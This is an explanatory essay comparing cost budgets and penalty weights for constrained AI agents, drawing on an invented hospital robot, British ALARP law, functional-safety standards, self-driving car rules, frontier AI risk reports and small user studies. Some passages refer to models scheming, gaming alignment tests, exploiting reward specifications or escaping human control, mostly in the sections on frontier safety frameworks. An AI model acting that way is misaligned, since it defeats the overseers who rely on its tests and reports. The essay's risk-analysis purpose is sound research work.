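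The agency could have published a range for the benefit. It is right that earlier analyses often gave single figures where the science supported only a range, but leaving the benefit blank beside a cost in dollars makes it easy to treat the benefit as zero. Even with the benefit left blank, the rule implies some price for the deaths it does or doesn't prevent.

EPA is also considering whether to treat health effects below the national air-quality standards separately, because people widely regard those standards as the line between clean and unacceptable air. This resembles the idea of a saturation point and raises the same question of whether harm stops mattering at the limit.

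### Who bears the harm, and how much of it

Workers in dangerous jobs receive some extra pay, but a visitor whom the hypothetical robot bumps into gets nothing from the faster deliveries, which benefit the pharmacy and the patients waiting for medicine. A penalty weight adds these gains and losses together as if they belonged to one person. Ackerman and Heinzerling complain that cost-benefit analysis ignores who gains and who loses, and Sunstein agrees that there is a problem if environmental risks fall especially hard on the poor. A budget doesn't fix this by itself, because a robot that averages 0.01 contacts per trip could still make almost all of those contacts with people in one waiting area.

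Ackerman and Heinzerling also object that a price allows companies to kill people as long as they pay enough. Similarly, a penalty weight sets no limit on harm if the task is valuable enough, as in the example of the invented robot when its delivery points doubled. If the deliveries really had become more valuable, a cost-benefit analyst would accept the extra contacts, since urgent medicine might prevent more harm than the contacts cause. But a regulator who had approved the weight while the robot was using the back corridor might be shocked to find fifteen times as many contacts.

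A budget would prevent that increase, but it limits contacts per trip, not the total. A robot that used its full budget would bump into twice as many people if the hospital ran it for twice as many hours.

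## The case for a ceiling with a duty to go lower

British safety law combines a limit on risk with something close to a price on it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets a limit on each person's risk, and below it the law requires employers to keep reducing risk until the next improvement would cost far too much for what it achieves. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains why the regulator uses both. A limit gives everyone a right to some protection, but it can force people to spend far more than the extra safety is worth. Weighing costs against benefits avoids that problem but puts no upper bound on anyone's risk.

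### Three regions of risk

HSE sorts risks into three regions. It rules out activities in the unacceptable region whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep them. In the tolerable region, people put up with a risk for the sake of jobs, electricity or other benefits, provided that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Risks in the broadly acceptable region are comparable to those people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE doesn't usually ask for further reductions there, although employers must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

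For the risk of death, HSE puts the boundaries at these annual figures per person:

| Boundary | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable / tolerable | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable / broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The scheme began with nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in 1988, suggesting 1 in 1,000 as the highest tolerable risk for any large group of workers for much of their working lives. It set the limit ten times lower for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE based these upper limits on the activities that are hardest to control and on international agreements. It defends the figure of 1 in a million by comparing it with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100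 a year over a lifetime.

HSE also regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of a single accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. That figure comes from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. These limits therefore reflect what officials and politicians were willing to accept in particular cases, and HSE calls them guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks.

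The upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work. An average firm that treated the limit of 1 in 1,000 as a budget to use up could have had twenty times as many deaths, and a reward-maximising agent might well treat a limit that way.

HSE's 2001 rules on hazardous substances also offered an answer to Ray and colleagues' idea of a saturation point. If a substance did minimal harm below some level of exposure, employers could generally aim for that level. If a substance had serious effects and no identifiable safe level, they had to stay below a maximum and then reduce exposure further, as far as was reasonably practicable. Contacts between a robot and hospital visitors look much more like the second kind of hazard.

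### What "reasonably practicable" means

The Court of Appeal defined the phrase in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An unsupported stretch of roadway had collapsed and killed a miner, and according to *Case Law* (2011), the Coal Board argued that supporting every road would cost too much for the risk involved. Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner can refuse a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them".

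HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* distinguishes ALARP from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company adopts a precaution only if the benefits outweigh the costs. Under ALARP, the company must adopt the precaution unless the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits. Spending £1 million to prevent five people from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

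The UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association works through a less obvious case, with fictional figures, in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026). A pipeline under a suburb causes an expected 0.000441 casualties a year. Extra patrols would reduce that to 0.000177 and cost £2,700 a year. The cost of preventing one casualty is then

£2,700 / (0.000441 − 0.000177) ≈ £10.2 million

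The guide values preventing a death at about £2.5 million, a British counterpart to the value of a statistical life, so the patrols cost 4.1 times what they are worth. They would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But UKOPA recommends treating a cost as grossly disproportionate only when this ratio exceeds about 10, so the operator must either run the patrols or lay protective slabs over the pipe, which have a ratio of 3.4. In a rural example, relaying the pipe with thicker walls has a ratio of 24.9, so the operator may refuse to do it.

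### Writing the duty into a training objective

The translation that follows is a construction of this reference, not a formula that HSE or any machine-learning paper has proposed. Training looks for the policy that maximises

J_r − k·v·J_c subject to J_c ≤ d_max

where

- d_max is the ceiling on expected cost per episode;
- v is the value of avoiding one unit of cost, measured in reward points;
- k is the disproportion factor, at least 1, which says how far the sacrifice may exceed the benefit before the agent can stop reducing harm.

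For the invented hospital robot, d_max is 0.01 contacts per trip. If the hospital values avoiding a serious injury at $500,000, then v is 125 points per contact, as before. Suppose the robot can also take the back corridor at half speed, which halves its contacts there but makes deliveries much slower. It can also stay in its dock. The table shows what the robot gives up with each step towards safety.

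| Invented option | Points per trip | Contacts per trip | Points lost per contact avoided, compared with the row above | As a multiple of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting area | 1.00 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Back corridor | 0.86 | 0.002 | 5 | 0.04 |
| Back corridor, half speed | 0.66 | 0.001 | 200 | 1.6 |
| No deliveries | 0 | 0 | 660 | 5.3 |

With a bare budget of 0.01, the robot goes through the waiting area on two trips in seven, because nothing rewards it for doing better. With the penalty added and k equal to 1, it always uses the back corridor, which prevents eight contacts in every thousand trips. With k equal to 3, it also slows down, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify because the loss from slowing down is 1.6 times the benefit.

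The ceiling matters if someone sets the penalty too low. If the hospital had badly undervalued injuries, so that k·v came to only 4 points, the robot would use the waiting area on every trip under the penalty alone. The ceiling would still hold it to 0.01 contacts instead of 0.03.

An engineer could train this agent with the Lagrangian method and one small change. The total weight on cost, w, would follow

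w ← max(kv, w + α(J_c − d_max))

The floor is now k·v instead of zero, so the agent always has a reason to avoid another contact.

If k is a constant as large as 10, however, every way of delivering medicine scores below zero and the robot never leaves its dock. UKOPA's guide explains that the law requires only what is reasonably practicable because economic activity would otherwise cease. HSE accepts a smaller disproportion when the risk is smaller. If the hospital likewise used a factor of 10 near the ceiling and 2 well below it, the robot would slow down but keep delivering. The engineer could also require a minimum rate of successful deliveries, as Roy and colleagues did for their game characters.

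The objective covers only part of the legal duty, because training can only choose among things the robot can do. A hospital with a duty to reduce risk would also have to consider softer bumpers, better sensors or a different delivery timetable, and review these options periodically as technology improved.

### Why avoiding harm might deserve extra weight

An economist would object to any k above 1, because society loses when a precaution costs more than the harm it prevents. The legal scholar Gregory Keating replies in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that this objection assumes what it needs to prove, namely that harms and benefits are interchangeable and that law should maximise the total.

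Keating compares three standards in American law. The strictest requires safety regardless of cost. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, for example, allows pesticide residue on food only where there is reasonable certainty that it will harm nobody. The most lenient requires only precautions whose benefits justify their costs. The middle standard, feasibility, requires companies to reduce significant risks as far as they can without endangering the long-run health of the activity. The Clean Air Act applies this standard to hazardous pollutants.

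Keating defends going beyond efficient precaution on the grounds that disability or disease damages a person's ability to pursue almost any goal they might have, while few benefits expand anyone's abilities to the same degree. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat a decision for society like a decision one person makes for themselves. Someone may reasonably accept a risk in return for a gain of their own, but it is much harder to justify a devastating injury to one person by adding up small conveniences for others.

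That supports giving harm extra weight, but it doesn't determine how much. It also applies less well to most of the robot's contacts, which do no serious harm. And when patients need their medicine urgently, delays harm them too, so a large k on contacts alone could leave them worse off overall.

The ALARP and feasibility standards also differ somewhat. ALARP allows a rich company to refuse a grossly disproportionate precaution that it could easily afford. The feasibility standard would require the company to keep taking precautions until the risk was insignificant or further precautions would endanger the activity.

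### Judging whether an AI model's risk is ALARP

Engineers have begun to apply the principle to machine learning. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's risk as the expected cost of the decisions people base on it. Its example compares three ways of finding defects in X-ray images of welds: a human inspector who charges £350 per image, a classifier alone, and a hybrid in which the classifier refers the more dangerous-looking defects to the inspector.

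For a sound weld, the hybrid costs about £44 on average, against £350 for the inspector. For a cracked weld, it costs £3,441, against £1,350 for the inspector, mostly because the classifier sometimes misses a crack and the weld may later fail. If the three types of defect are equally common, the hybrid is cheaper overall only when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. The comparison favours the inspector, because Di Francesco and colleagues assume that the inspector never makes a mistake.

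They also count uncertainty about the classifier as part of its risk. It correctly identified all 60 test welds with a defect called lack of penetration. Yet they estimate that relying on it for such welds would cost over £1,100 more per image than using the inspector, because 60 correct answers can't rule out an occasional expensive miss. More testing could reduce that uncertainty, but they calculate that for 100 images of this kind, perfect testing would be worth at most £5,107. They treat the risk as ALARP once further testing costs more than it is worth.

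This is a useful way to decide how much testing to do, but the stopping rule is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with k equal to 1. If k were 3, a company would have to pay up to about £15,300 for the same tests.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, propose applying ALARP to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, as part of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear operators have written them since the 1960s. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers mostly adopt the term and then test a finished model, instead of recording how they reduced each hazard from the start of development.

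Feakins and colleagues give the example of a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research reported could cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept what remains. Under the test in Edwards, however, a large reduction isn't enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. The developer would have to show that the burden of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

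### Who decides what is reasonable

Critics can fairly call "reasonably practicable" vague. HSE admits that it has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross, and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which considerations count. As a starting point, its nuclear inspectors use a disproportion factor of up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. In Ireland, according to UKOPA's guide, a company must use a factor of at least 2 and robustly justify anything below 10. SHP, a health and safety magazine, adds that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, decided long before the 1974 Act that HSE now enforces.

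The vagueness of the factor k matters less when every plausible value leads to the same decision. Using the back corridor costs the invented hospital 4% of what it is worth, so the duty requires it at any plausible k. Only the decision to slow down depends on whether k is 1 or 3. Writing the duty as a training objective would also force the hospital to state k and v, which outsiders could then dispute.

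HSE avoids most such calculations by asking whether a company follows good practice, meaning precautions that HSE already recognises as satisfying the law. That won't help much with frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that the field has no stable scientific consensus and that its emerging practices often conflict with established risk management. A developer would therefore have to justify its precautions from first principles far more often than a pipeline operator does.

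Another problem is that the company responsible for the risk also does the cost-benefit analysis, and it has every reason to overstate the cost of a precaution and understate the harm. The British system limits this by putting the burden of proof on the company and letting inspectors reject its analysis. According to a draft of HSE's advice, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), companies should justify their costs, use cautious assumptions and test how much the result depends on them. The draft also rules out using cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk.

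Without an inspector, much of that protection disappears. In Feakins and colleagues' account, the decision to accept the remaining risk belongs to the "risk owner", who for a frontier model would usually be the developer. A regulator inspecting the hospital robot would also need to check the reward function, because doubling the delivery points with v still at 125 would halve the value placed on avoiding an injury.

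### When the harm has no upper bound

The hardest case, which Feakins and colleagues raise themselves, is a model with even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. They note that the severity of the harm, and therefore the risk, appears to be infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem because it lets a developer go ahead once further reductions would be grossly disproportionate.

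But ALARP doesn't solve this problem. A developer may refuse a precaution only if its cost exceeds k·v·Δp, where Δp is the reduction in the probability of the harm. If v is infinite, that product is infinite for any reduction, however small, so no finite cost would justify refusing a precaution, and the developer could never stop adding them.

Putting a finite value on the catastrophe helps only a little. If it would kill the 8 billion people now alive, and each death is valued at £2.5 million, then reducing its probability by one in a million is worth £20 billion. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £200 billion on that reduction. But nobody can currently measure a one-in-a-million change in the probability of such an event, so a developer could get almost any answer by changing its estimate. The £2.5 million figure is also based on small risks to individuals, and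 there is little reason to think it applies when everyone might die.

HSE's framework is better here because HSE doesn't let benefits outweigh a risk in the unacceptable region. HSE believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are. For a harm of that kind, a developer must show that it is below the ceiling before it calculates what further safety would cost.

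## The case against relying on a number

A manufacturer can fairly easily show that a machine's rate of dangerous failures is below a ceiling when those failures come from parts wearing out. It can run a few thousand relays until they fail, calculate a failure rate per hour, and combine the rates of all the parts in a circuit. Many safety engineers think no comparable method works for software, let alone for learned behaviour, so they distrust any requirement that consists only of a rate.

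### Failures that come from the design

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as a controller that has to stop a train. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a component has degraded. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and recurs in the same circumstances until somebody removes the cause. All software failures are systematic because software doesn't wear out.

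Suppose the hospital robot meets its budget of 0.01 contacts per trip, but all its contacts happen because its vision software fails to recognise one model of wheelchair. The robot bumps into every wheelchair of that model it encounters, which happens on 1 trip in 100. Then the hospital opens a spinal clinic, and the robot encounters that model on 1 trip in 10. The average rises to 0.10 contacts per trip, ten times the budget, although nobody has changed the software.

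Expected cost has always been an average over the situations an agent meets, and a relay's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, as a defender of budgets could point out. But engineers know roughly how heat and load affect a relay, while nobody can predict how an undiscovered design error will affect the robot in a new clinic. Backups also help less against design errors, because two copies of the robot's software would miss the same wheelchair, whereas two relays rarely fail at the same moment by chance.

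IEC 61508 therefore combines numbers with rules about how engineers work. It assigns each safety function a band of dangerous failure rates, but engineers calculate only the rate of random hardware failures against that band. For software, they follow tables of techniques, such as design reviews and restrictions on the programming language, which get more demanding as the consequences of failure get worse. An annex also describes how to estimate a failure probability for existing software from its record in use. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, follows much the same pattern.

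Engineers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run, but this reveals little about learned behaviour, because a single test image can run every line of the code behind a neural network. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, instead requires a safety case that covers the whole product, including the parts that learned from data. An independent assessor checks the case, and the company attaches measurable indicators to its claims. If the company claims that a car detects pedestrians in the rain, and road data show the car missing them, the claim fails regardless of the overall accident rate.

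A requirement also doesn't have to include a rate. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a safety goal that no single failure shall cause loss of life, which engineers can check by going through the possible failures one at a time.

The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and check it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that those involved in the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

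### Why one average is not enough

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, objects to defining "safe enough" as a single rate, even a measurable one. Developers of self-driving cars often aim for a "positive risk balance", which means a car that is safer than a human driver, usually measured in deaths per mile. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Koopman and Michael Wagner argue that a national fatality rate is a poor target, and that the comparison should use the roads and conditions where the car will drive, count injuries, and consider who bears the risk. A car that stays on quiet streets in good weather could have a lower fatality rate than the national average and still be less safe than human drivers in the same conditions.

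Koopman and William Widen go further in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They argue that beating human drivers on net risk isn't enough, because net risk leaves out things such as negligence, equity and the transfer of risk from one group to another. The wheelchair fault illustrates such a transfer. Suppose the porters whom the robot replaced made 0.02 contacts per trip, a tenth of them with wheelchair users. The robot has then halved the total but raised contacts with wheelchair users from 0.002 to 0.01 per trip.

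Staying within budget is also a weak excuse for negligence. A company that knew about the wheelchair fault and left it alone because the robot was within budget would be in much the same position as a driver who tries to excuse running a red light by pointing to twenty years of careful driving.

An engineer could answer the first objection with more numbers, such as a separate budget for contacts with wheelchair users. That is a good idea for any group that somebody thinks to list beforehand, but it doesn't help a group whose problem nobody has noticed.

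### The careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen to compare self-driving vehicles with human drivers instead of setting a numerical target. The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024 according to the law firm CMS, requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. Ministers will use the statement to decide which self-driving vehicles may use public roads. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads than Britain would have without self-driving vehicles.

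In a draft published in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles*, the Department for Transport considered a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it for now. Britain has no large self-driving fleet, so the data could not show in the short to medium term whether vehicles met the target. Collision figures also arrive only after a vehicle has been authorised. A fair benchmark is hard to find too, because safety varies between types of road and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions.

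The draft instead sets out ten principles, most of them about behaviour. Vehicles should obey traffic law, respond to hazards early, adapt to the weather and behave predictably. They should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to one group of road users, which partly addresses Koopman's objection about risk transfer.

The public also seems to think about the question in terms of behaviour. In six workshops that the department commissioned, people readily described careful and competent driving by what a driver does, and rarely mentioned accident statistics. They moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. But they found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version for automated lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to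 enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The department reasons that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers, but this inference is weak. A vehicle with a flaw like the invented robot's could pass every behavioural test, as long as none included a wheelchair that triggered the flaw. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) raised another difficulty, telling the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences, because human driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions.

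Britain still needs statistics, because the Act requires ministers to report every year on how the self-driving fleet performs, including whether it has made the roads safer. Such statistics become informative as fleets grow. The department cites research by the American operator Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than with average drivers, though the research did not compare them with careful drivers.

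A comparative standard may also suit manufacturers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) suggests that Britain's approach could help them put vehicles on the road because it appears to let designers argue for well-founded trade-offs within the law.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The government plans to put the final statement before Parliament for approval in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). A draft United Nations regulation contains the same standard and would require manufacturers to produce a structured safety case. In June 2026, the department expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

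### Capability thresholds in frontier AI

Companies that build frontier AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. Most rely on capability thresholds, meaning that the company promises stronger safeguards if tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as substantially help someone build a biological weapon. The frameworks typically don't state what probability of catastrophe the company would consider too high.

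*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should state a risk tolerance, ideally as a probability and a severity of harm over a period of time. In a fictional example, a developer wants less than a 1% chance per year of causing $500 million in economic damage. If its model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the developer must protect the model to a specified security level to stay within that tolerance. The tolerance and the capability threshold together determine which safeguards the developer needs.

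Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a budget that a developer may spend on different capabilities, much as a trained agent spends its cost budget. They would prefer regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

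*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because its thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

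The scores need some caution because the assessors work at SaferAI, which created the framework that supplied their criteria. A low score shows that a company doesn't follow SaferAI's recommendations, not necessarily that its models are dangerous. The vague wording is still a practical problem, because California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, and breaches of a promise to keep risk "acceptable" are hard to prove. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors. That is a worse comparison than Britain's careful driver, since competitors can all lower their standards together.

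Sceptics reply that any stated probability would be a guess. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on investigations for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that good results on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to game them. Campos and colleagues concede that linking capabilities to probabilities of harm remains difficult.

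Cotra is also dissatisfied with verbal claims, and thinks the ones companies make now are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence, and to work more like scientists testing hypotheses than auditors of a safety case.

### What it takes to judge that a risk is "low"

Anthropic's reports describe risk in words rather than with a number. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

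Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight main claims, as a safety case does. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that shows up across its behaviour and that the company has missed. The report gives four separate arguments for this claim, but the conclusion of each is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

The combined strength of the four arguments depends on how much they overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts at even odds and thinks each argument alone would cut the odds to a third. Together, the arguments would cut the odds to 1 to 81 (about 1.2%) if they are independent, but only to 1 to 3 (25%) if they all rest on the same evidence. A reader can't tell from the phrase "very unlikely" how much overlap the company assumed.

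Engineers who prefer arguments to numbers could reply that the report at least shows what the rating depends on. It depends partly on the claim that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". That could stop being true with the next model, and readers given only a figure of 1% would not know that the figure depended on it.

This supports the engineers who prefer arguments to numbers. If the risk is low because the models are limited, the rating could go out of date with the next model, and a figure of 1% alone would not have shown that. However, the review was itself limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it redacted nothing.

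Capability thresholds can be hard to judge even with better access. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### An unstated tolerance is still a tolerance

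A company that releases a model has accepted some chance of harm, whether or not it states a figure. Campos and colleagues point out that its choice of safeguards implicitly sets a tolerance, which most outsiders can't infer. Stelling and colleagues add that a stated tolerance makes it easier to notice when standards slip. For example, Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. If the tolerance were stated, outsiders could ask whether the new thresholds keep the risk below the same level as the old ones. They can already see that a rating went from "very low" to "low", but they can't tell how close the risk now is to the most the company would accept.

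The engineers object mostly to estimates of risk, whereas a tolerance is a decision about how much harm is acceptable. A company or regulator can make that decision before anyone knows how to measure the risk. Aviation regulators, for example, limit catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours, but they don't ask manufacturers to calculate a failure rate for software. They require a development process that gets stricter as the consequences of failure get worse.

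A hospital could similarly keep its robot's budget of 0.01 contacts per trip and also require a safety case that explains what causes the contacts, who gets hit and which changes to the building would make the figure unreliable. The wheelchair fault would then be a reason to stop the robot even while it stayed within budget.

A stated number can still give false reassurance. A developer could announce a risk tolerance of 1% a year, survey some friendly experts, report an estimate of 0.5% and get credit for rigour. For cyberattacks that cost $500 million, a few years of incidents across the industry might reveal estimates that were far too low. Outsiders could not use such a record to correct an estimate for a catastrophe that nobody survives, so they would have to judge the estimate by the evidence and reasoning behind it.

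## Can people choose a budget that means something to them?

A budget is only useful to a hospital if somebody there can choose it sensibly. A manager who sets a budget of 0.01 contacts per trip should have some idea of what the robot will do, and should still agree with the number after watching it. Researchers have tested people on several related tasks, including setting reward weights, listing goals and naming target levels. Most of these studies are small, and they provide weaker support for budgets than one might expect.

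### Specialists struggle with weights

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to program an agent for a simple game. Food is in one corner of a small grid and water is in another. The agent has to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

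Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted rewards that would make even a perfect learner behave wrongly in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave the agent 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty. These values rank the two situations reasonably, but the agent collected the 0.3 points at every step, so its best policy was to stand by the water and drink forever. Most participants (83%) ranked situations this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up.

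Many of them also overfitted, submitting rewards that worked much worse with a standard algorithm than others they had tried. Booth and colleagues found this in 15 of the 22 people (68%) who tried several sets of rewards and ended with one that worked in at least the easiest layouts. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step would have been enough, but nearly everyone added something to it.

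A budget wouldn't solve this problem, because costs add up too. If the invented hospital's cost function assigned 1 to a contact and 0.3 to a near miss, four near misses would use more of the budget than one contact.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners with master's or doctoral degrees a harder task. They had to tune eight weights so that a simulated spacecraft would land the way an expert wanted. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips, the expert's preference in each pair, and the points their current weights gave each clip. Six participants also saw an alignment score between −1 and 1, which rose as their weights matched more of the expert's preferences.

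Agents trained on those six people's weights reached the landing pad with a mean success rate of 0.63, compared with 0.20 for the five people without the score. The standard errors were large, at 0.18 and 0.20 respectively. With five people, a mean and standard error of 0.20 would result if one person's agents succeeded almost every time and the other four people's agents almost never did, so the result depends heavily on who happened to be in each group.

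Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the alignment score and 50 times without it. They couldn't train an agent along the way to check their choices, as an engineer normally would, so the study may overstate how often weights fail in practice. The study is also better evidence for feedback than for budgets, since a designer could show people the score and still ask them for weights.

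### Goals feel easier than rewards

For *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) recruited people online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. Fifteen of them watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They then tried to write instructions that would produce the same behaviour, once by listing the facts that should be true at the end and once by giving points to combinations of facts and actions.

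Most participants (87%) found goals easier than rewards, and rewards took about 80% longer to write. But only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards. The goals often included facts that were true only partway through the video, such as the robot holding the suitcase, even though it couldn't still be holding the suitcase after putting it down.

Rani and colleagues then changed the videos to highlight each fact as it stopped being true, and five new participants got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right. In a third version, with points for facts alone, 15 people got 67% of each right. Another 15 people picked which of three videos matched a given goal or set of rewards, and were right more than 90% of the time for both goals and rewards.

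The clearer videos seem to have mattered far more than the choice between goals and rewards, although this is based on only five people. Similarly, a hospital manager could find a budget much more natural than a weight but be no better at choosing one. The goals in this study were also end states that involved no numbers or chance, so it remains unclear whether the same people could choose sensibly between budgets of 0.01 and 0.002 contacts per trip.

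### Naming the levels you want

An experiment published in 2024 tested something closer to budgets. 164 economics and business students at the University of Málaga tried to balance economic, social and environmental aims that could not all be fully met. One group typed in the level they wanted for each aim, and a program returned several attainable results. Another group looked at a result and said which aims should improve and which could get worse. The rest started from a poor result and repeatedly picked from options that improved every aim.

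Afterwards, the students described how their final result compared with the one they had imagined at the start, and why they had stopped.

| What the students did | Students | Result similar to the one imagined | Stopped because they were satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set target levels | 56 | 7 (13%) | 40 (71%) |
| Said what should improve or could worsen | 44 | 17 (39%) | 40 (91%) |
| Picked from steadily improving options | 64 | 26 (41%) | 50 (78%) |

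Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 13% and 39% or 41%. But each group worked in its own session with a different program, absences left the groups unequal in size, the counts depend on how the researchers sorted written answers, and the students had little at stake.

The low figure for targets may reflect the students' hopes more than the method. Several wanted high economic and environmental levels together, which was impossible, and discovering that is useful to a student. The program also didn't have to meet their targets and could miss all of them at once, whereas an agent with a cost budget has to meet the budget first.

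Still, a manager who doesn't know what is attainable could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the manager of the invented hospital asks for 0.0005 contacts per trip because it sounds strict enough. Even at half speed in the back corridor, the robot makes 0.001 contacts per trip, so it can meet the budget only by staying in its dock half the time. Showing the manager the attainable combinations of safety and speed beforehand would prevent that mistake.

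### Sliders, hard rules and soft rules

Some designers have tried to let people say how strict a rule is without having to work out a weight or a limit. *VeriPlan* (2025) describes a program in which a language model makes a plan, the user writes rules for the plan, and a slider sets how strictly the program enforces each rule. In a task to plan a patient's route around a hospital, one participant set two rules at 100% to protect the patient and a third at 70%, as a kind of negotiation.

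Seven of the 12 participants found the sliders useful for flexible tasks such as scheduling, but the sliders seemed less relevant in the hospital task, where the rules were stricter. Four participants couldn't tell what a given percentage would do and had to guess. A strictness of 70% resembles a penalty weight, because it expresses how much a rule matters but not how often the program will break it. A user could easily think it means the program will follow the rule 70% of the time.

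Lee, Wang and colleagues later dropped their slider. *U-Define* (2026) instead has users sort their rules into hard and soft ones. A formal checker looks for any violation of the hard rules, and a language model rates the plan out of five stars for how well it follows the soft ones.

Twelve everyday users tried setting hard and soft rules while planning a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party, and all of them valued the distinction. They rated the program significantly more useful with both kinds of rule than with hard rules alone, but not significantly more useful than with soft rules alone. Six professionals, including a construction superintendent and a grant accountant, relied mostly on hard rules, which suited their regulations, budgets and deadlines.

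The everyday users expected a hard rule to hold without exception. Six of them became more frustrated when the program misread a hard rule or missed a violation, and one called a repeated miss "a deal breaker". This could be a problem for cost budgets, because a budget sounds like a hard rule but permits some harm. A visitor who hears that the hospital has a limit on contacts may feel misled to learn that it allows ten in every thousand trips.

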